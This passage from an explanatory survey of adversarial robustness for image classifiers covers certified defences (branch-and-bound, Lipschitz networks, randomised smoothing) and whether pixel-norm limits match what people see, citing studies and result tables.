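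Branch-and-bound verifiers remove such errors by splitting the problem into two cases, one where the unit's input is negative and one where it is positive. The unit is exactly linear in each. If the bounds prove the network robust in one case, the verifier drops that case. Otherwise it splits the case on another unit. With 30 undecided units there can be 2³⁰ cases, or about a billion. As Brau and colleagues explain, deciding exactly whether such a network is robust is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this growth in the worst case.

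Tighter bounds are better than plain intervals for checking a finished network, but worse for training one. Melis and colleagues cite one possible explanation, that tight bounds make the loss less smooth and harder to minimise. The best recent methods mix interval training with adversarial training. Melis and colleagues first trained a teacher network with PGD. They then trained a student of the same design to match the teacher's confidences even on attacked images, and added the interval loss with a small weight. A branch-and-bound verifier certified the student.

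| Dataset and L∞ budget | Teacher, clean | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, clean | Student, AutoAttack | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.4% | 93.8% | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7% | 72.4% | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6% | 42.0% | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8% | 33.2% | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

The student's certified accuracy is at most 3.3 points below its accuracy under attack, so the verifier misses few robust images. The larger loss comes from making the student provable at 8/255, which lowers its clean accuracy by 20 points. When Melis and colleagues reduced the weight of the interval loss on TinyImageNet, clean accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but then fell sharply.

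### Networks whose output cannot change faster than the input

A function is L-Lipschitz if the distance between two outputs is never more than L times the distance between the inputs. If a network's scores have this property for L2 distance, its certified radius follows from the margin, which is the highest score minus the second highest:

R = margin / (√2 · L)

If the scores are 4 for frog, 2 for cat and 1 for truck, the margin is 2. The shortest way to close it is to lower the frog score by 1 and raise the cat score by 1, which moves the list of scores by √2. If L is 1, the image must move at least that far, so the answer is certain within a distance of 1.41. If L is 100, that distance falls to 0.014.

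A large margin therefore guarantees little when L is large or unknown. Brau and colleagues show that an ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 photograph, but that this margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 has a certified radius of 0.24 around the same photograph.

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a valid L for the whole network, but it is usually far larger than necessary. Twenty layers that each stretch distances by up to 2 give a product of about a million. Computing the smallest valid L exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks. Researchers therefore build networks in which no layer can stretch distances, mostly by using orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length.

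A penalty during training keeps the weight matrices only approximately orthogonal. To keep them exactly orthogonal, a network can compute them from unrestricted parameters with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, or the training algorithm can move directly from one orthogonal matrix to another. In each case, the loss must also reward large margins, because a network that gives every image the same scores is useless even though its answer never changes.

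In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) penalised violations of the Lipschitz limit only at randomly sampled points. Their best MNIST model kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD at an L∞ budget of 0.2, while the models without the penalty almost completely failed. This is a test result, not a certificate, because the model may break the limit at points they did not sample.

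Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled these networks up to two billion weights in *LipNeXt*. They replaced convolutions, whose weights are hard to keep orthogonal, with a step that shifts some of the signals by one position. On CIFAR-10, with generated images added to the training set, their best network had 92.7% clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy was 81.7% at an L2 radius of 0.14, 68.6% at 0.28 and 55.8% at 0.42. On ImageNet, a network trained for a radius of 1 had 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy. Transformers are not yet an alternative, because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant unless designers modify them.

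### Randomised smoothing

The methods above need access to a network's weights and restrict its design. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee that needs neither. They start from any classifier f and build a new one, g, which returns the class that f chooses most often when random noise is added to the image:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(x + noise) = c )

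The noise is normally distributed and independent for each pixel value, with standard deviation σ. Suppose f chooses the top class with probability at least p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B. Then no perturbation with an L2 length below R changes the answer of g, where

R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed number lies less than z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back into z. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01,

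R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16

An attacker can spread this distance over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, so the guarantee covers an L∞ change of only 1.16/√3,072 = 0.021, or about 5.4/255. On an ImageNet image it covers about 0.8/255.

### Why the guarantee holds

Suppose there are two classes, frog and cat, and the classifier f labels a fraction p_A of the noisy copies of an image x as "frog". An attacker then moves the image by δ. Among all classifiers with the same p_A at x, the proof uses the one that labels the fewest noisy copies of x + δ as "frog".

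1. Moving the centre of the noise from x to x + δ makes some noisy images more likely and others less likely. How much the likelihood changes depends only on how far an image lies in the direction of δ.
2. The worst classifier answers "frog" for the images that lose the most likelihood and "cat" for the rest. Its boundary is therefore flat and at right angles to δ.
3. A fraction p_A of the noise around x must fall on the frog side, so the boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x.
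4. After a move of length ‖δ‖ towards the boundary, the frog's share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). It stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and this distance equals R. In the example above, the share of "frog" answers is 99% at the start, at least 88% after a move of 0.58 and at least 50% after a move of 1.16. With more classes, the same argument also limits how large any other class's share can become, and at R this upper limit equals the lower limit on the top class's share.

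The worst-case classifier, which has a flat boundary, fits the known probabilities and gives the wrong answer just beyond R, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone. A real network is usually not this worst case and may withstand larger changes.

### How the number of noisy copies limits the radius

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They classify 100 noisy copies to guess the top class, then another 100,000 to count how often f chooses it. From this count they compute a value that p_A exceeds with 99.9% confidence, and set p_B to 1 minus that value. If the value is below one half, the program abstains and issues no certificate.

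Even if all n copies get the same label, p_A could be slightly below 1. The highest value that the data support is 0.001^(1/n), which sets a ceiling on the radius. For σ = 0.5 the ceilings are:

| Noisy copies | Highest provable p_A | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 2.17 |

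Each tenfold increase in computation raises the largest certifiable radius by less than the previous one did. That radius also grows in proportion to σ, the standard deviation of the noise, but more noise hides more of the image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifier with σ = 0.25 had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, it had 44% clean accuracy and 12% certified accuracy at a radius of 3.

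### Adding a diffusion denoiser

Smoothing works only if f can classify very noisy images, which a standard model can't. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained f on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead describes placing a specially trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The guarantee still holds because the theorem applies to any f, including a denoiser followed by a classifier.

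Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a public diffusion model as the denoiser and a public classifier, and trained neither of them further on ImageNet. They matched the model's noise setting to σ and denoised each copy in a single step. Running all the steps took far longer and gave lower accuracy, probably because later steps fill in details that the original did not have. The certified accuracies on ImageNet were:

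| L2 radius | Smoothing, 2019 | Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 71.1% |
| 1 | 37% | 54.3% |
| 2 | 19% | 29.5% |
| 3 | 12% | 13.1% |

The best earlier result at a radius of 0.5 was 57.0%. At a radius of 3, an earlier method with a classifier trained specifically for smoothing did better, at 23.4%. Part of the gain at small radii comes from the classifier, which was trained on extra images that the earlier methods did not use. On CIFAR-10, with a classifier trained further on denoised images, certified accuracy was 79.3% at a radius of 0.25 and 65.5% at 0.5.

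DiffPure, the purifier by Nie and colleagues, uses nearly the same components but gives no certificate, because it classifies one noisy copy instead of counting votes over many. Later papers improve on the 2022 smoothing method. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses errors that denoising leaves in the image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) varies the noise level between images, because a single level can't do well at both small and large radii.

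### Cost, dimension and abstention

Hu and colleagues object to smoothing because a certificate takes thousands of passes through the network, while a Lipschitz network needs one. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet photograph. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier processes 825 images per second, so classifying 100,000 noisy copies of one image takes two minutes, and certifying the full test set takes two weeks on one processor. Classifying an image without certifying it is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds for 100 copies in Cohen and colleagues' test. Classification alone is enough for a user who only needs to know the defence's overall certified accuracy, but not for one who needs a guarantee for each new image.

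A smoothing certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which Hu and colleagues consider too high for security. They add that lowering it takes many more copies, but the formula suggests that without them the radius would shrink only slightly. If all 100,000 copies agree, lowering the chance of error from 0.1% to 0.0001% reduces the radius from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

The formula for R does not depend on the number of pixels, so a fixed radius allows less change per pixel in a larger image. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can also tolerate more noise. If someone enlarges a picture to four times its width and height, averaging each block of 16 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter. The defender can then use four times as much noise and certify four times the L2 radius, which allows the same change per pixel as before.

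This reply shows that the guarantee need not get weaker with resolution, but it doesn't make the guarantee strong under L∞. Covering all L∞ changes of up to 4/255 on ImageNet takes an L2 radius of 6.09. With σ = 1, the defender would have to classify about 12 billion noisy copies of an image, and all of them would have to receive the same label. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) also describes small L∞ radii as a theoretical limitation of smoothing.

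An attacker can also exploit abstention. Just inside the certified radius, the correct class may have barely more than half of the votes, so a program that uses 100 copies will usually give no answer. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the correct class keeps a clear lead. In the example with R = 1.16, the frog keeps at least 75% of the votes up to a distance of 0.83. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, their program abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. Certified accuracy counts abstentions as errors.

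### Certified and tested accuracy at the same budgets

The table compares some of the highest certified accuracies with robust accuracies that other classifiers kept under attack.

| Dataset and budget | Certified accuracy | Method | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ 0.3 | 94.0% | Interval and adversarial training | 94.6% (same network) |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 2/255 | 65.1% | Interval and adversarial training | 72.4% (its teacher) |
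| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 40.4% | SortNet, a Lipschitz network | 75.0% (Wu and colleagues' transformer) |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 65.5% | Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser | 79.5% (DiffPure) |
| ImageNet, L2 2 | 30.4% | Smoothing | 70.4% (Wang and colleagues' billion-weight network) |

The gap is widest at large budgets. Most of the gap at 8/255 comes from the networks rather than from loose proofs, since Melis and colleagues' student network kept only 36.7% accuracy under attack. SortNet has 54.8% clean accuracy, compared with 95.8% for the transformer. Lipschitz networks have long led at 8/255, so *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) leaves that budget out of its comparison of recent interval methods.

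At 2/255 the ranking depends on whether a small chance of error is acceptable. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) notes that an L2 guarantee from smoothing can be converted into an L∞ one. On CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 0.5 covers every change of up to 2.3/255, so Carlini and colleagues' 65.5% also holds as a certified accuracy at 2/255. That is slightly above the 65.1% in the table, and their classifier has 91.2% clean accuracy instead of 79.2%, but it is also much larger and was trained on more images. For L2 limits on ImageNet, smoothing reaches 54.3% certified accuracy at a radius of 1, compared with 22.4% for Hu and colleagues' Lipschitz network.

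### What a certificate covers

A certificate covers only its stated norm and radius, along with any smaller set of changes that lies entirely inside that region. An L∞ certificate for 8/255 guarantees an L2 radius of only 0.031, because a larger L2 change could fall entirely on one pixel value and exceed the L∞ limit. Rotating an image slightly or shifting it by one pixel can change many values by large amounts, so none of these certificates covers such changes. A certificate also doesn't prove that every image in the certified region still shows the original object.

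The proof also assumes exact arithmetic and a correct program. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues found errors in the published code for certifying one type of Lipschitz network. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an L2 radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. A common way of estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so a program that stops early uses too small an L and reports too large a radius. Methods that approach the value from above avoid this error.

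## Whether norm limits match what people see

Certificates and robust accuracy both count an unchanged answer as correct, which is right only if a person would still see the original object in every image within the limit. A limit meant to represent real threats must also include the changes that attackers would make.

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) set out two conditions for a norm limit to match what people see. A small norm is sufficient for similarity if any two images within the limit of each other look alike, and necessary if any two images that look alike are within the limit. They concluded that norms can fail both conditions. How badly norms fail depends on the dataset and the size of the limit.

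### People's answers at 8/255

Bartoldson and colleagues ran the most direct test of the usual CIFAR-10 limit. AutoAttack made their best model misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled these altered images and marked each answer as high or low confidence. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, labelled them too. The three team members then labelled the unaltered originals.

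Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. The other 727 images, about 7% of the test set, were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most labellers gave the same wrong answer as the model, because the picture now seemed to show another class. The rest showed no clear object.

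On average, people labelled about 64% of the altered images correctly, 25 percentage points lower than for the originals. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 altered images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. That is close to the ceiling that the same team's scaling laws predict for classifiers.

This figure is only a rough estimate of human accuracy. People never saw the other 7,371 images, and misreading 2% of them would lower the estimate to 89%. AutoAttack was also aimed at the model, so images designed to confuse people might lower their accuracy further. But many of the 2,629 images were hard to begin with. People misread about 11% of the originals, which accounts for roughly 3 of the 9.5 points by which they fell short of 100%. Some of the 727 images may therefore have been unclear before the attack. Three colleagues are a small sample, though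 each one's accuracy fell by at least 21 points.

The invalid images still show that a limit of 8/255 allows some real changes of class. If an image within 8/255 of a horse looks like a dog, it does so whichever classifier is tested. More of the 10,000 images may have such neighbours, since the study attacked only one model.

The same problem can arise in training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that, after ten steps of PGD, looks like something between a horse and a dog. Adversarial training would train the classifier to label this image a horse.

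### Perturbations that change people's answers

Papernot and colleagues provided earlier evidence that altered images stay readable by testing 349 people on MNIST digits. People read 95.3% of the unaltered digits correctly, 90% when the attack had changed fewer than 14.29% of the pixels, and 71% when it had changed more. However, the attack selected pixels for their effect on a network, not on human readers.

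Sharif and colleagues tested both aims with 399 people. Some saw unaltered images, some saw images altered to fool only a network, and others saw images altered by a similar amount to fool people as well. To make this last set, a team member edited each digit by hand. For the photographs, the attack also lowered structural similarity, a standard measure of image quality, between the altered image and the original. The table gives people's average accuracy.

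| Dataset and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool a network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The result for digits is the strongest evidence that norm limits don't match what people see. The hand-edited digits differed from the originals in about 35 of 784 pixels on average, only slightly more than the 32 that Papernot and colleagues' attack needed. The CIFAR-10 results are less relevant to standard tests because the changes were much larger than usual. An L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the usual limit, and an L∞ distance of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255.

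Perturbations optimised against a robust model can also mislead people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered photographs by an L2 distance of up to 30, showed each one for a fifth of a second, and asked people to choose among nine animal classes. At the largest distance, people shown perturbations from a robust model chose a class other than the source class about 90% of the time. When the perturbation targeted a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Perturbing the photograph using a standard model, or blending it with one from the target class, had almost no effect.

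Small changes that work together can mislead people even when random noise of the same total size does not, so people share some of the weakness that classifiers have. Disrupting people's answers still took a perturbation about twice as large as the one needed to disrupt a second robust model's answers to the same degree.

An L2 distance of 30 is ten times the budget used to train the robust model. If spread evenly, it changes each value by about 20 brightness steps, while the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 allows at most 4. Gaziv and colleagues' main result therefore does not show that changes within the usual limit affect what people see.

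Much smaller changes can influence people without changing the label they would give. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two altered versions of the same photograph, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like a named class, such as which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. When pixel values could change by at most 2 brightness steps, people picked the version altered towards the named class 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network not used to make the images picked that version 85.3% of the time.

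The effect on people was statistically reliable but tiny. People also made relatively few errors classifying single images altered by 16 steps, twice the usual CIFAR-10 limit. Bartoldson and colleagues found more confusion at 8 steps, possibly because their images had 32×32 pixels instead of 256×256 and their attack targeted a highly robust model.

Researchers disagree about how often people share a network's mistakes. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could reliably predict a network's labels, even for images that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement was weak, and that it fell almost to chance after controls for the choice of images and answer options. Veerabadran and colleagues partly avoided this problem by asking different questions about the same pair of images. People's choices changed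 with the question, so they were not simply picking the less distorted picture.

People may also disagree about what an image shows. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that images near a network's class boundary look different to different people. If so, some altered images have no single correct label to preserve.

### When a classifier is too robust

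A limit that is too large makes a test unfair and also rewards classifiers for ignoring changes that people can see. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call the resulting errors invariance-based adversarial examples. People see the changed image as belonging to a different class, but the classifier still gives the old answer.

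The lower half of a handwritten 3 looks like that of a 5, but the 3's upper stroke is on the right instead of the left. If erasing ten pixels on the right and drawing ten on the left turns the 3 into a 5, the two images differ in 20 pixels, the same number as in one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples.

Shifting the original 3 sideways by one pixel leaves it a 3 but changes at least two pixels in every row that the digit occupies. If the digit is 20 rows high, the shifted 3 differs from the original in at least 40 pixels, so it is further away than the 5. A classifier robust to that many pixel changes must also label the 5 as a 3. A limit below 20 pixels avoids that error but gives no protection against the shift, so no L0 limit solves both problems.

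Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a perfect distance to replace norms is as hard as classification. A perfect distance would always place images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, so a program could classify any image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

Distances between the images in a dataset can make a limit look safer than it is. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, compared MNIST digits other than 1s and found that the closest pair from different classes, a 3 and a 7, differed in 63 pixels. An attacker can change a digit's class by altering fewer pixels, because the altered digit does not have to be in the dataset.

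To find such changes automatically, Tramèr and colleagues took a digit, searched for the training image of another class that best matched it after small rotations and shifts, and copied over some or all of the difference. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a digit other than the original.

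| Limit | Method | Successful alterations |
|---|---|---|
| About 25 pixels | Program | 55% |
| L∞ 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| L∞ 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| L∞ 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| L∞ 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

The usual limit on MNIST is 0.3, so even the standard test allows alterations that change the true class of a substantial minority of digits. On successful alterations at this limit, an undefended network's output matched people's labels 33% of the time, while the output of the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained at 0.3 never did. The first-layer thresholds described earlier probably explain this. People can see a grey stroke of brightness 0.3 on a black background, but the network removes it before it classifies the digit. The comparison involves few images, since most alterations at this limit failed.

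Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network proven to have at least 87% accuracy on MNIST at a limit of 0.4. On 100 images altered by the program, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was mathematically correct, but the labels it guaranteed were wrong for many of the altered images.

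Such a network can still do well on ordinary test images because MNIST contains only centred, upright digits with little grey. Some features predict the label in this dataset without defining the digit. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, and a change of 0.4 hardly affects that count because most pixels are nearly black or white. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

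Photographs have the same problem at larger distances. In one ImageNet example, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of L2 length 19. Random noise of the same length left the bird easy to recognise. Small objects are especially vulnerable, because covering one changes few pixels. Tramèr and colleagues also cite a cat that took on the look of a patterned shower curtain, another ImageNet class, after a change of 16/255.

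### Rotations, patches and printed objects

Many changes that leave an object recognisable far exceed the usual limits. Sharif and colleagues measured two CIFAR-10 photographs that another team had slightly rotated and shifted to fool a network. The network classified a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck, although people would still see a dog and a horse. Each alteration changed at least 3,010 of the image's 3,072 values and had an L2 length of at least 15.83, more than thirty times the usual limit. In each image, at least one value moved by 0.87 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 222 brightness steps.

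Raising the norm limit enough to include such rotations would also admit almost any other change. A defender could instead limit the angle and the shift directly, but this would protect the classifier only against rotations and shifts. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) points out that models hardened against L∞ perturbations remain vulnerable to small rotations and shifts.

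A patch, such as a printed sticker, can change the pixels in a small area by any amount. On a 224×224 image, a 50×50 patch covers 5% of the pixels. The change can have an L∞ norm of 1 and an L2 norm as high as 87, while the usual L2 limit on ImageNet is about 2. An L0 limit high enough to allow the patch would also let an attacker change the same number of pixels scattered across the image, or cover a small object completely.

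An attack that uses a physical object may have no original image to measure pixel changes from. Researchers have made eyeglasses that fool face recognition and 3D-printed objects that fool image classifiers. These designs have to work from different angles and distances and under different lighting. To achieve this, an attacker can average gradients over many simulated views, much as Athalye and colleagues did to defeat random resizing. A limit on each pixel doesn't describe this task, because the attacker controls the object's shape and printed pattern, not the values the camera records.

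### What real attackers need to preserve

Gilmer and colleagues argued that the rules of a test should come from the attacker's situation. They sorted attackers by what an altered input has to preserve:

| What the attacker must preserve | Example | Does the attacker start from a given image? |
|---|---|---|
| Particular content | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter | Yes |
| An ordinary appearance | Wearing a disguise past cameras and guards | No |
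| A type of content | Putting an advertisement in a spam image | No |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition | No |

None of these attackers has to keep each pixel within a few brightness steps of an original. A spammer can design the whole image from scratch. Someone trying to pass as another person at a guarded entrance would do better to wear a realistic mask than patterned glasses, because the glasses would fool the camera but not the guard.

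Gilmer and colleagues applied the same reasoning to stop signs, a common example in papers on defences. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or cover it with a bag. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because signs also fall over in the wind.

The stop sign argument is persuasive against claims that invisible perturbations are the main danger on the road. It is weaker against attacks that use stickers, because human drivers can still read a sign with a few stickers, so it may go unrepaired for longer than a fallen sign. Gilmer and colleagues accept that attackers may benefit from being hard to notice, but they do not treat this as a strict requirement.

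The usual reply is still that norm limits are only a minimum test. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that norms are imperfect models of perception but give an explicit threat model.

This reply works only while the limit is too small to change an image's class. A classifier that fails within such a limit has made a mistake by people's standards. With a larger limit, even a perfect classifier would fail on some images, and a classifier could pass by ignoring what people see. Evidence from Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is a fair minimum test for most images but not all. A limit of 0.3 on MNIST is harder to justify.

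### Perceptual distances

One alternative is to replace the norm with a measure closer to human vision, such as structural similarity, which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 for identical images. Sharif and colleagues found that structural similarity can be low for images that look alike and high for images that show different things. It was only 0.36 for the horse before and after its slight rotation, but 0.89 for pictures of two different animals. Adding noise to one of those animal pictures gave a similarity of 0.77, lower than the 0.89 for replacing the animal.

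Newer measures such as LPIPS pass both images through a trained network and compare its internal activations. In 2021, Laidlaw and colleagues proposed limiting attacks by a distance of this kind instead of a pixel norm. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an average LPIPS distance of 0.067 for perturbations of up to 8/255, compared with 0.074 for cropping an image by two pixels and resizing it, and 0.006 for saving it as a high-quality JPEG. LPIPS therefore rates the small crop and the perturbations as similar in size, whereas a pixel norm can rate the crop as far larger.

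Perceptual distances can also distinguish attacks that have the same norm budget. Shirian and colleagues found that, with the same L1 budget on ImageNet, capping each change at 4/255 lowered one attack's median LPIPS distance by about 68%. They do not claim that people would find the capped perturbations harder to see. LPIPS relies on a neural network, which an attacker may also be able to fool, and the proof by Tramèr and colleagues shows that a perfect distance is not easy to find. Perceptual distances can improve on norms, but people still have to check at what distance labels begin to change.

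A defender could also combine limits, for example by allowing either a small rotation or a small pixel change. This covers more harmless alterations, but Sharif and colleagues warn that it also allows every change of class that either limit allows on its own. Requiring an alteration to satisfy both limits rules out more changes of class but also more harmless alterations.

### Removing invalid images and asking people

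Bartoldson and colleagues propose keeping the norm and removing images that the attack makes invalid. Without the 727 invalid images, their model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy rises from 90.46% to 96.46%. Removing these images gives a better idea of how far the model is from human performance.

However, the correction considers only images that the model got wrong. Some of the other 7,371 altered images may also have changed class, in which case the model's answer was counted as correct for matching a label that no longer applied. The list of invalid images also depends on the model under attack, so each model would need its own human check, or the models would have to share a list that fits some better than others. Removing an image discards information, because a smaller change to the same image could still be a fair test. Sharif and colleagues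 suggest setting a separate limit for each image, but doing this at scale would require an automatic way to find how far each image can change before its label does.

A more radical option is to drop the distance limit and ask people what each altered image shows. Google took this approach in 2018 with the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge, proposed by Brown and colleagues. *Rethinking Adversarial Examples* (Jabary, 2025) credits the challenge with popularising a definition of adversarial examples based on preserved meaning instead of invisible changes. Jabary's attack overlaid photographs with geometric patterns like those in hCaptcha, a test that websites use to block bots. It fooled classifiers about as often as existing methods while using much less computation.

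People can judge rotated images, patches and new photographs without a formula for similarity. But they are too slow to check every step of an attack during training, and no one can prove that a classifier withstands every image a person might accept. Contests that rely on human judges are therefore better suited to testing finished defences than to training or certifying them.

Scionis and colleagues propose reporting full curves of accuracy against perturbation budget. Readers could then choose the range where labels are still reliable, perhaps below 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The proposal still uses a norm to measure perturbations, so it does not cover rotations or printed objects. At large budgets, the curves also count some correct answers as errors, because people would give the altered images new labels too.
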